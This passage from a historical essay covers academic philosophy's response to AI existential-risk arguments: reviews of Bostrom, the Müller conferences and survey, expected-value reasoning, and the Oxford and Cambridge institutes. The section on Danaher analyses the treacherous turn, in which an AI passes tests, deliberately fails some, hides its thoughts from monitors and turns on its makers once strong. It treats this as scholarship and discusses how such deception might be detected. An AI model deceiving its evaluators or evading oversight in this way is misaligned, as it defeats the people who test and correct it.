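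MIRI replied, as defenders of orthogonality usually do, that understanding morality does not make a machine moral. The proposal also has a timing problem. The machine can't work out what the dead would have thought until it is very intelligent, and by then its makers need it to care about the answer and need some way of knowing that it reports the answer honestly.

Davis also wanted every machine to have an off switch it could not reach, perhaps one that set off a small grenade inside it. He thought this would be easy to install, since we build the machines. That may be true, but someone still has to decide to press the switch, and nobody has a reason to if the machine has always behaved well.

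Goertzel was the only one of these reviewers to challenge both theses directly. Writing in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, he called orthogonality a strange thing to dwell on, because so many things are possible in principle. His example was that the laws of thermodynamics allow your head to rearrange itself into a three-headed robot chicken, yet nobody prepares for that. He found the convergence thesis too vague to argue against, because Bostrom's "wide range" of goals might mean 90 per cent of them or a hundredth of 1 per cent.

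Goertzel also doubted that powerful machines would protect their goals. Suppose one machine builds only successors that share its goals, while a rival builds whatever successor is strongest. The rival has more designs to choose from, so its descendants should win. This is a good argument about which machines would survive a long competition. Goertzel added that Bostrom had not explained why the winners would be hostile to people, but the argument for AI risk does not require hostility.

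In *Machine Smart*, a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Dan Gordon did not discuss either thesis and instead asked how anyone would get from the software of the time to general intelligence. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but had not then mastered any general body of knowledge. He conceded that scale alone might be enough, and the AI systems of 2026 owe much of their ability to scale. He half-seriously described Bostrom's plan for more research as a job for life for philosophers.

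Of the five reviewers, only Thorn, Brundage and Goertzel addressed orthogonality or convergence by name, and two of them accepted both. Searle objected that computers have no motives, which would make both theses irrelevant if true. Most of the objections were about how fast machines would improve and how much power intelligence would give them. Thorn was the only one of the five in a philosophy department, so the reviews are weak evidence of what moral philosophers thought of the chapter on goals.

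### God, evil and the treacherous turn

The most original response from a philosopher was Danaher's (2015) paper *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, published in *Minds and Machines*. Danaher granted most of Bostrom's argument and examined one step in it. He had first raised the problem with that step in July 2014 on Philosophical Disquisitions, where he stressed that Bostrom might still be right. He wrote as a sympathiser and distinguished his comparison with religion from the charge that believers in the singularity rely on faith.

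The comparison begins with an old argument against the existence of God. A good and all-powerful God would allow terrible suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. We cannot think of any good that requires this suffering, so probably none does, and such a God probably does not exist.

Sceptical theists reject the step from "we can see no good reason" to "there is probably no good reason". They say we have no grounds for thinking that the goods we know about are a fair sample of all goods. If you look at a lawn from an upstairs window and see no ants, you have learned very little about whether there are any. On this view, our failure to see a reason for the deer's suffering is no evidence that God lacks one.

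A natural objection to Bostrom's argument is that engineers could keep an AI in a closed, simulated environment, test it in many realistic situations, and release it only if it always behaved well. Bostrom replied that an unfriendly AI might work out that behaving well was the way to get released, and reveal its real goals only when it was too strong for anyone to stop. He called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, a safe AI and a clever dangerous one would behave identically during the tests.

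Danaher pointed out that both replies block an inference from how things seem to how they are. Both also depend on the gap between our minds and a far greater one. He considered whether Bostrom meant only that tests can fail, but thought the book supported a stronger reading. Bostrom uses the treacherous turn against several safety proposals and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly. For example, an AI might let its programmers destroy it because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals.

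### The costs of taking it seriously

Critics of sceptical theism argue that it has unacceptable moral consequences. Most people who found a child tied to a tree in a wood, bleeding and close to death, would help at once. But sceptical theists have said that, for all they know, such suffering serves a greater good. On the critics' view, they should therefore have no idea whether to intervene. The critics conclude that theists should give up this defence, though some theists deny that it has this result.

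Danaher thought the treacherous turn might have similarly bad consequences, but only for our dealings with machines. Bostrom had written that an AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide its progress, and might disguise its thoughts if it suspected its programmers were monitoring them. If so, Danaher reasoned, a dangerous AI could already exist. Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson might be pretending to be simple until we trusted it with our roads and hospitals.

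Danaher drew two opposite arguments from this. One is that the conclusion is absurd, so Bostrom should abandon or revise the idea of the treacherous turn. Engineers have always learned from tests, mostly with success, and refusing to trust them seemed to Danaher a restricted form of David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. We cannot refute that doubt, but we ignore it in practice. On this argument AI may still be dangerous, but we can go on testing it cautiously, as we have other technologies.

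The other argument is that the possibility looks absurd only because we are used to machines much simpler than a superintelligence. If so, we should be more frightened than Bostrom is, stop all AI research now, and hope that no existing machine has already crossed the threshold. We also could not weigh the benefits of AI against the danger, because a machine that cures diseases today might be doing so to gain our trust. Danaher noticed that we would have less evidence about an AI than theists think they have about God. Theists believe that God made the whole world, so everything we experience is some evidence about him, whereas we would know an AI mainly from its behaviour in an artificial test.

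Danaher did not choose between the two arguments. He thought that people debating superintelligence needed to decide how likely a possibility has to be before they should act on it.

### How much good behaviour can show

The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the case. Hume's doubt applies to everything we learn from experience, including that the sun will rise tomorrow, while Bostrom's arises only when the thing being tested gains by passing. If a restaurant is clean for scheduled inspections, we can suspect that it is dirty on other days and still trust experience in general.

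The parallel with theism is also looser than Danaher suggests. Sceptical theists appeal to reasons that we may be unable to grasp, but Bostrom's basic case rests on one we can easily understand: a machine benefits from cooperating until it no longer needs us. The parallel is closer for subtler schemes, such as the AI that arranges its own destruction, because there we would be guessing at plans beyond our understanding.

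The absurd results also depend on treating good behaviour as no evidence of safety, when it may be limited evidence. Suppose there are 200 AIs, 100 safe and 100 dangerous. Of the dangerous ones, 80 are clumsy and fail each test half the time, and 20 are skilled deceivers that always pass, as the safe ones do. After ten tests, almost all the clumsy ones have failed, leaving 100 safe AIs and 20 deceivers, so the chance that a remaining AI is dangerous has fallen from a half to a sixth. The tests were useful, but a thousand more would barely lower that chance, because nearly all the remaining AIs always pass.

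Both of Danaher's arguments are much weaker if we ask how many machines are likely to be deceiving us. Watson in 2015 showed no sign of the abilities that long-term deception requires, and its designers had no reason to think it had them, so the sensible estimate for machines like it was close to zero. We can dismiss the worry about deception for Watson without dismissing it for a machine that understands what a test is. The worry therefore gives no reason to stop work on machines as limited as Watson was.

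Some people still object that such fears are immune to evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the charge in its title, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that it is a mistake to insist on only one kind of evidence. Both have a point. If someone would accept nothing as evidence of safety, nobody can check their claim. But Bostrom's argument is about what we can infer from good behaviour, and there is other evidence to examine.

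One question is how deception develops in weaker machines. Goertzel thought treacherous turns were possible but saw no reason to expect them, and he suggested experiments to find out when they occur and whether a machine's relationship with its makers makes them less likely. Bostrom allowed that an AI might not immediately hide its first thought of deceiving people, but he expected it to do so quickly.

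Evidence can also come from inside the machine. In 2026 developers and outside testers put models in staged situations where misbehaving would benefit the model, read the reasoning that models write out before they act, and examine activity inside the networks. If such methods caught half of the 20 deceivers without rejecting any safe AI, the chance that a remaining AI was dangerous would fall from one in six to one in eleven. But models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and they don't write down all their reasoning.

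A treacherous turn can also happen without any earlier deception. Bostrom imagined a machine that sincerely tries to please its sponsor until it is intelligent enough to see that turning the sponsor into a grinning idiot would work better, rather like Yudkowsky's AI that rewires its programmers. An inspector who looked for hidden plans before then would find none. To catch this danger, testers would have to work out what the machine's goal would lead it to do with abilities it does not yet have.

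## Conferences and peer review: what Minds and Machines and JETAI published

*The Superintelligent Will*, Kornai's proposal, Brundage's critique of machine ethics and Omohundro's 2014 paper all reached journals through conferences that Vincent Müller organised, alone or with colleagues. Müller had asked whether a superintelligence must have goals. He taught philosophy at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki and held a research fellowship at Oxford.

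### Thessaloniki, 2011

Müller held the first conference, "Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence", at Anatolia College on 3 and 4 October 2011. Müller (2011), in *Report for "The Reasoner"*, counted 52 speakers after double-blind review. Dreyfus warned of the first step fallacy in the opening talk. In the last keynote, the philosopher James Moor warned of a "last step fallacy", the idea that we should not begin work on robot ethics because we do not know whether machines will ever be fully responsible agents.

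Bostrom's paper and Dreyfus's both came from this conference. Müller, as guest editor, put Bostrom's first and Dreyfus's second in the 2012 special issue of *Minds and Machines*, then three papers on cognition, robot consciousness and computation. His introduction calls them the leading invited papers from Thessaloniki. The conference's website, PT-AI, promised that the invited papers would go to the journal, and later congratulated the authors on passing two stages of review.

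Müller invited Bostrom before the referees reviewed his paper. They could demand changes or reject it, but Müller's invitation brought the subject to the journal. Bostrom also sat on the thirty-member programme committee, and one sponsor was an Oxford programme on future technology to which both men belonged by 2012. But the committee included Colin Allen and Jordi Vallverdú, who both criticised the Singularity Institute's ideas in print.

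### AGI-Impacts, 2012

The next conference, AGI-Impacts, was about the risks themselves. It took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012, straight after the annual meeting of researchers who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of specialised programs. Most of the researchers at that meeting stayed for it. ISPR's *Call* (2012), a reprint of the call for papers, lists five organisers, all from the Oxford programme: Armstrong, Bostrom, Müller, Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

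They asked how to predict the effects of superintelligent machines, how to keep such machines safe, and how to be rigorous in a "non-experimental academic field". They promised that a selection of papers would appear in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI). The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for the best paper on safe designs or goals. According to the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the prize went to Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky had earlier attacked Hibbard's plan for teaching machines about happiness.

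Müller reports in his editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, that the organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11, or 28 per cent, after double-blind review. Omohundro and the security expert Bruce Schneier gave keynote talks. Nine of these 13 contributions arrived in time for the journal and passed a further review by Müller, who also checked them with plagiarism software. One of the nine was Omohundro's keynote, so eight of the 39 submissions, about a fifth, became articles. Müller mentions no review of Omohundro's paper other than his own.

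### The editorial

Müller argued that the case for research on AI risk does not depend on believing that human-level AI is near. If the stakes include human extinction, he wrote, even a 3 per cent chance is reason enough, since anyone would get off a plane that had a 3 per cent chance of crashing. This is a persuasive reason to do research, which takes few resources compared with the harm it might prevent. But he chose 3 per cent as an illustration without deriving it, so the argument will not persuade someone who puts the chance at one in a billion. The analogy is also imperfect because getting off the plane removes the passenger's risk entirely, while research may not remove the risk from AI.

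His remark that academics had largely discredited the word "singularity" contrasts with his earlier writing. In 2011 he had seen "a move towards respectability" for the subject, and in his 2012 introduction he had called the idea that machines might surpass human intelligence "now acceptable". The change was mostly about the word. Contributors to the issue wrote about superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, and none used "singularity" for the future of AI. Only one of the 39 submissions had the word in a title or subtitle. The subject stayed respectable partly because people stopped using a name that linked it to Kurzweil.

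Müller was less sure that the work itself was respectable. He worried that it might look like "theological speculation", because existing AI was too limited to show what form a superintelligence would take and because something far cleverer than us might be beyond our understanding.

### Five famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper in the issue, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), examined how far anyone should trust claims about future AI, including the claim that it would be dangerous.

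Researchers at MIRI had collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 included a date for AI's arrival. Excluding dates after 2100, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the year they were made, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

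Experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody can get that feedback about a machine that does not exist. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished "grind", hard work with a fairly predictable result, from insight, which is much harder to schedule. They asked how anyone could predict when mathematicians would settle the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested that AI might be a similar problem.

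Armstrong and colleagues then took five famous predictions, worked out what each one implied about the future, and looked for hidden assumptions. The oldest was the 1955 proposal for a conference at Dartmouth College, which predicted that ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on getting machines to use language, form abstractions or improve themselves. The proposers were leading experts, and some had built computers, so Armstrong and colleagues thought that this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available, yet it was badly wrong. A sensible reader at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, who had no training in AI. But in 1965 Dreyfus correctly predicted that computers would struggle with ambiguity, though he went too far in suggesting that they might be near their limits.

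Armstrong and colleagues drew a prediction from the intuition behind Searle's Chinese room. The argument itself seems to predict nothing, because Searle allowed that a program might behave exactly like a person. But if brains understand and programs do not, a team that builds an AI from brain-like parts should manage to imitate human conversation before a team that writes ordinary programs does. They thought it too early to judge the prediction. Software on ordinary chips has since produced fluent conversation, which counts against it, although that software is a network loosely inspired by the brain.

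Only Kurzweil's predictions received a test with data. Armstrong and colleagues split what he had written in 1999 about the year 2009 into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments:

| Assessment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
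| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

One volunteer assessed every statement, supplying about a third of all assessments, but averaging by volunteer changed the results by only about one percentage point. Armstrong and colleagues called Kurzweil's score of 42 per cent impressive because many of his predictions were quite specific. One assessment that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108, or 94 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of steadily improving computers deserved more trust than his own judgement.

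The fifth case was Omohundro's paper on AI drives. Armstrong and colleagues thought it nearly certain that an AI with an ordinary goal could come to seek resources and protect itself, but they thought the claim that it very probably would do so needed more assumptions. Humans are intelligent, but many turn down high-powered careers, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. An AI might also decide that turning itself into a strict maximiser of expected utility was too dangerous, because it could permanently lose any value it had failed to write down. They suggested treating Omohundro's agent as a simplified model, like an economist's supply and demand curves, that designers can compare with a real system.

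This verdict is more careful than those most critics or defenders gave at the time. But Armstrong and colleagues also offered some weaker evidence for the danger. Critics kept proposing easy ways to remove it, and the people who had warned of it could always point out flaws. This evidence depends on the defenders, including Armstrong, being right about those flaws, though he and his colleagues said that it was not proof.

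### The expert survey

Müller's second "Philosophy and Theory" conference took place in Oxford on 21 and 22 September 2013. The Society for the Philosophy of Information's *Events* (2013) lists Dennett and Floridi, who thought that superintelligence was a distraction, among the invited speakers. Neither has a chapter in the resulting book, *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2016). Müller reports there that he accepted 34 of the 103 submitted abstracts after double-blind review by at least two referees. The authors then openly reviewed one another's full papers, and nine more papers dropped out. Most of the book's 33 chapters concern computation and cognition, and the last is Müller's survey with Bostrom.

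For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in late 2012 and early 2013. They avoided the phrase "human-level" and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked when it would exist, how soon a much greater intelligence would follow, and whether the long-run effect on humanity would be good or bad. The table gives medians, except in the last column, which gives the average probability of a "bad" or "extremely bad" effect.

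| Group | Replies | Even chance by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that level | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki 2011 participants | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts participants | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

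The median dates respondents gave for such machines were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for an even chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. The mean date for an even chance was 2081 because some respondents gave very late dates. About one in six said the chance would never reach 90 per cent.

Müller and Bostrom summarised the replies to their survey as a one in three chance of a bad outcome. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised. In the other two groups the figure was about one in five. The gap was wider for an "extremely bad" effect, meaning an existential catastrophe. The conference groups put the chance of this at 18 and 24 per cent, and the others at 6 and 8. The summary also describes the bad outcome as a result of the move to superintelligence, although the question was about machines at the level of a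 typical worker.

People who found the subject silly may not have answered the questionnaire. Dreyfus refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire" and let Müller and Bostrom quote his refusal. They pressed 28 others who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to draw any conclusion from. They saw the survey as a way to find out what people thought, not as a reliable forecast. They also knew that predictions of AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, and 2040 was then 27 or 28 years away.

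Still, the survey showed that people outside Oxford shared the worry, since even the most-cited authors gave a bad outcome a probability of about a fifth. The worry was also decades old. Müller and Bostrom found that the AI researcher Donald Michie had polled 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

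These opinions date from 2012 and 2013, and the copy that Müller and Bostrom posted online in August 2025 does not update them. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey of AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records. Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

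### What the referees could certify

The same few people organised the conferences, edited the results and wrote some of the papers.

| Person | Thessaloniki 2011 | AGI-Impacts 2012 | Oxford 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller | Organiser, editor | Organiser, editor | Organiser, editor, co-author of the survey |
| Bostrom | Committee member, invited author | Organiser | Co-author of the survey |
| Armstrong | | Organiser, co-author | Made graphs for the survey |
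| Ó hÉigeartaigh | | Organiser, co-author | |
| Sandberg | Speaker | Organiser, author | Helped to word the survey |

The study of predictions is the clearest case. Two of its three authors were organisers of the conference, and the third, Kaj Sotala, worked on it as a MIRI researcher, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2014). They thank the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and Müller, the editor who published them. The journal received the paper on 28 March 2013 and accepted it on 25 April, according to the Oxford Martin School's page for the paper by Armstrong and colleagues. Four weeks is quick, though the conference had already reviewed its submissions.

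None of this is improper, and special issues often grow out of an editor's own conference. Organisers wrote or co-wrote only two of the nine articles in JETAI, and Müller printed Kornai's attack on a thesis that his co-organiser Bostrom had named. But double-blind review works poorly in a small field, where a referee can often guess who wrote a paper. The referees also compared the submissions with one another, so their approval is stronger evidence that a paper was among the better ones on AI risk than that specialists outside the group thought the subject worth pursuing.

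Readers outside the group found the issue. Müller (2016), in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that it had about 20,000 downloads in its first year, and that three of the journal's five most downloaded papers came from it. By 9 June 2015, the journal's contents page for the *Special Issue* (2014) had recorded about 22,400 views, counting downloads and online reading together. Omohundro's paper, a vivid piece about a chess robot and the only one of the nine that had not come through the double-blind competition, accounted for 17,559 of them. Sandberg's paper on the ethics of brain emulation had 2,020, the study of predictions 702, Brundage's paper 526 and Kornai's 62. No article had more than two citations, though fourteen months is a short time for citations to accumulate.

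The downloads led the publishers to suggest a book, and CRC Press published it in 2016 as *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, with the nine papers and two new chapters. Daniel Dewey's chapter considered how to reduce the danger from a very rapid rise to superintelligence. Mark Bishop's chapter argued that there was no good reason to fear extinction, because machines will lack consciousness, understanding and insight, and that people should worry about military AI instead. Müller's summaries of the original nine papers don't suggest that any of them rejected the worry so completely.

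Müller thought the two chapters showed a divide between "normal ethics" and "existential risks". He complained that Bostrom's side had dismissed consciousness and meaning in a footnote, the same one MIRI had used against Searle. He thought there was probably something to learn about AI's future both from critics such as Dreyfus and from AI's successes, and wrote that both sides might be wrong about whether superintelligence will ever exist.

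## Philosophers who argued for action on AI risk

In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller argued that a 3 per cent chance of extinction would be enough to justify research. A philosopher could agree and still doubt that advanced AI will probably destroy us. Others believed that it probably will, or something close to that, and some raised money, founded institutes or wrote for newspapers. Not everyone who took such action was as pessimistic. Huw Price, for example, co-founded a research centre at Cambridge while saying that he had not seen a strong case for great pessimism.

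### Chalmers's hundred people

Chalmers thought the arguments were well worth discussing but did little campaigning. He defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion on Australian television in 1996 and spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, in 2009. He made his case for action in reply to Dennett and McDermott, arguing that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century would justify a hundred people working on the subject.

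Chalmers argued that nobody could judge whether thinking about the singularity would help without first doing a good deal of it. His argument is easy to accept because he wanted a hundred people to do this work, about the size of a large university department, and the world would lose little if it came to nothing. He put no figure on the chance of a disaster, and someone who expected a singularity to be wonderful could also want a hundred people to study it.

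### Bostrom's institute

Bostrom thought the danger was real, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which he built, came to study it, though it did not start with AI. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, paid for its first three years from a much larger gift to Oxford. According to Sandberg, 60 per cent of its money up to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20 per cent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risks, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety.

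Bostrom had two arguments for action. The one in *Superintelligence* depends on disputed claims about goals and intelligence. The other is more general. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) argues that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value, whether the risk comes from AI or an engineered plague.

His colleague Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, also came to the subject from ethics. Ord had founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to measure how much good a donation does. People who already compared charities by lives saved per pound had an obvious reason to consider risks that threaten everyone.

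### Price and the Cambridge centre

Price described how he came to work on AI risk in the *New York Times* on 27 January 2013. In the summer of 2011, he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. He already knew Martin Rees there, who had written the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Price introduced Rees to Tallinn, and the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Its first executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, previously the administrator of Bostrom's institute.

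Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, gave a three-step argument that AI is a cause for concern:

1. The level of human intelligence is an accident of biology. A brain has to fit through the birth canal, for instance.
2. That intelligence accounts for our success as a species.
3. Technology will probably let us get past the biological limits, by changing our own minds or by building machines that do what brains do, only faster and better.

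Huw Price compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji, where we have lived for hundreds of generations. He argued that if technology changes our intelligence or creates something more intelligent, the most important fixed point in our lives will start to move. He saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that we would come through in reasonable shape.

This argument requires neither an intelligence explosion nor an account of what a machine would want, but it does require that orthogonality be a serious possibility. Price could not find grounds for confidence, but someone who is sure, as some Kantians might be, that more intelligent minds are also morally better does have them.

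He also asked people who think machines will always lack something human how far AI could progress, whether to the level of our fish ancestors or of the first mammals, and what biology did next that no machine could do. He thought the missing ability would matter little, because an automated furniture factory that seized the resources we live on would be dangerous even if it couldn't do philosophy.

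Tallinn had compared precautions against catastrophe to wearing a seat belt. Price added that many people leave the belt off in taxis, out of optimism or because caution isn't cool. Usually this makes no difference, but sometimes people get hurt needlessly. Price thought that worrying about catastrophe "may have similar image problems", but he worried anyway because, in this analogy, all the children are in the back of the car. Looking uncool was also less of a risk for a professor with a famous chair than for a graduate student.

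### Preventing extinction from any cause

In August 2013, Peter Singer, one of the best-known living moral philosophers, argued publicly for preventing human extinction, together with Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage, a former student of Singer's. Beckstead had defended a similar view that May in his philosophy dissertation at Rutgers, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013).

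Beckstead, Singer and Wage (2013) never mention AI in *Preventing human extinction*. They put the chance of an asteroid wiping us out this century at about one in a million, then list bio-engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies" as other risks. Readers who knew the debate could guess that the last phrase included AI. But the proposed measures are better bunkers, more asteroid tracking, disease surveillance, lower emissions and less nuclear proliferation, none of which would do much against a superintelligence.

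They mainly ask how bad extinction would be, and answer with the example of Toba, a supervolcano whose eruption may have nearly killed off our ancestors about 70,000 years ago. If it had killed them all, their suffering would have been trivial compared with the loss of the 3,000 generations and 100 billion lives that followed. They think the same is true of extinction now, because the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years.

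Many people reply that those who never exist lose nothing. Beckstead and colleagues answer that existence can clearly be bad for someone, such as a child whose life is short and full of pain. If it could be bad but never good, they argue, having children would always be wrong, because it would risk harm with no benefit to make up for it. This is a strong reply to anyone who counts only the child's interests, but a critic could say that the benefits to the child's parents and friends make the small risk acceptable.

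### The expected-value argument

Beckstead and colleagues measure a risk by multiplying its probability by how bad the outcome would be, which is why these philosophers cared about small changes in probability. Riedener calculates in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* that, for a standard utilitarian, raising humanity's chance of survival by a millionth of a percentage point is as good as saving about a billion lives for certain.

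A millionth of a percentage point is one chance in a hundred million, so the calculation assumes that about 10¹⁷ people will live if we survive:

10¹⁷ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁹ lives

If we count only the seven billion people alive in 2013, the same change is worth 70 lives, so nearly all the value in this example comes from people who do not exist yet.

The argument depends less on future people when the probabilities are larger. If AI has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, and research could reduce that chance by a tenth, the research would lower the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. With seven billion people alive, that would save 700,000 lives in expectation. Someone who gives no weight to future generations could still think the research worth funding.

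### Can a tiny chance justify anything?

If a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, expected-value reasoning seems to justify almost anything. Bostrom had published a version of this problem in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), which the Future of Humanity Institute later listed among its key papers. In it, an unarmed mugger talks Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising a fantastic reward. Suppose a mugger promises to create 10²¹ happy lives, and you think there is one chance in 10¹⁸ that he can do it. The expected value is 1,000 happy lives, which is worth more than any wallet, and if you hesitate he can always promise more. The same reasoning could justify giving money to an institute because it might reduce the risk of extinction by some tiny amount that nobody can measure.

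The most direct reply is that the probabilities in the AI debate were not tiny. Chalmers used 1 per cent and Müller 3 per cent, and people often take precautions against smaller risks. Beckstead and colleagues point out that nobody would ignore a one in a thousand chance of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but Pascal's mugging is about what one person's payment will achieve. If a hundred researchers together cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9, each can claim a reduction of one in 10,000, which is too large to be Pascalian. In 2013, though, nobody knew whether they would reduce the risk at all.

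Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg had raised a different problem in 2010, about extremely small estimates of risk. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their calculation contains a mistake, and the chance of disaster would then be one in a thousand, the real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times their figure. The argument is sound, and it counts against anyone who confidently puts the risk from AI at one in a billion. It also strengthens the mugger's case, since we might be mistaken about him too.

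Later philosophers found it hard to say when a chance of an enormous benefit becomes too small to pursue. The Global Priorities Institute, founded at Oxford in 2018, lists several of their papers among its publications, including "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" by Beckstead and Thomas. The paradox is roughly as follows. Suppose you can swap a certain benefit for a 99 per cent chance of one a thousand times greater. That seems sensible, and so does the next swap on the same terms. After 2,000 swaps, you have about one chance in 500 million of getting anything. To avoid this, you must refuse some swap that looks just as good as the ones before it. Wilkinson accepts the uncomfortable result, that the tiny chance is better, in "In Defence of Fanaticism".

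In "High Risk, Low Reward", Thorstad, the critic of the intelligence explosion, instead questioned how much we would gain by reducing extinction risk. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, we can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Halving the risk in this century alone would raise the average to 4.5, because the later risks would remain. To get anything like 10¹⁷ lives, we would have to believe that the risk will soon fall almost to nothing and stay there. Some advocates of Friendly AI did believe this, because they expected a well-designed superintelligence to protect us from everything else. So the largest estimates in the general argument may depend on one of the most speculative claims about AI.

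### How much depended on the disputed claims

Price, Chalmers, and Beckstead and his colleagues mostly argued from general considerations, namely that extinction would be terrible, that we know little about how to prevent it, and that finding out would take few resources. Someone could accept all of this while rejecting the orthogonality thesis or expecting slow progress. But Bostrom's work on AI relies on the disputed claims throughout.

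The general considerations do not show that AI deserves more attention than asteroids, however. Suppose a singularity has a 1 per cent chance of happening this century, and one singularity in ten would end in extinction. AI would then be a thousand times more dangerous than the asteroids in Beckstead and colleagues' example. Someone who thinks intelligence brings kindness would estimate a much lower chance that a singularity ends in extinction, and the difference might vanish. Orthogonality, instrumental convergence and fragility are reasons to choose the higher figure. Philosophers could therefore found an institute for existential risk without these claims, but they needed them, or some other evidence about machines, to put AI at the top of its agenda.

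### Who signed the 2015 open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, published an open letter on AI. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to a notice of that date from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The Future of Life Institute later counted 11,251 signatures.

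*AI Magazine* printed the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with more than a hundred of its earliest signatories. Apart from junior researchers at Bostrom's institute, those who were most clearly academic philosophers are Price, Bostrom, Ord, Müller and James Moor. The list also includes, from neighbouring fields, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who advised CSER, and the machine ethicist Wendell Wallach. Chalmers and Singer are not among these early signatories. All five philosophers had already worked on the subject, Moor as an editor of *Singularity Hypotheses*, so the list is not evidence that concern had spread to other philosophers.

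A signature also does not show that someone accepted the classical arguments. The signatories agreed that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction. Wallach signed it although he and Allen had accused Omohundro of the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety asked people to sign a much more specific statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chalmers, Singer and Peter Railton signed it, and so did Dennett, who had compared the singularity to an urban legend eight years earlier.

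### What became of the institutes

Bostrom's institute grew quickly after *Superintelligence*, and at its peak it had about 40 staff. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. But in 2020 the Faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds, and much of the grant remained unspent. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation.

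Sandberg blames the Faculty's bureaucracy for the institute's closure in 2024. His colleagues joked about a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number they had needed to get one small grant into their account. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also reports complaints about the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that it had suffered badly for being uncooperative, and a senior colleague wrote in a resignation letter that Bostrom had neglected its relations with the university. In 2023 Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had sent in 1996, for which he had apologised. The university concluded that he was not a racist and, by his account, told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

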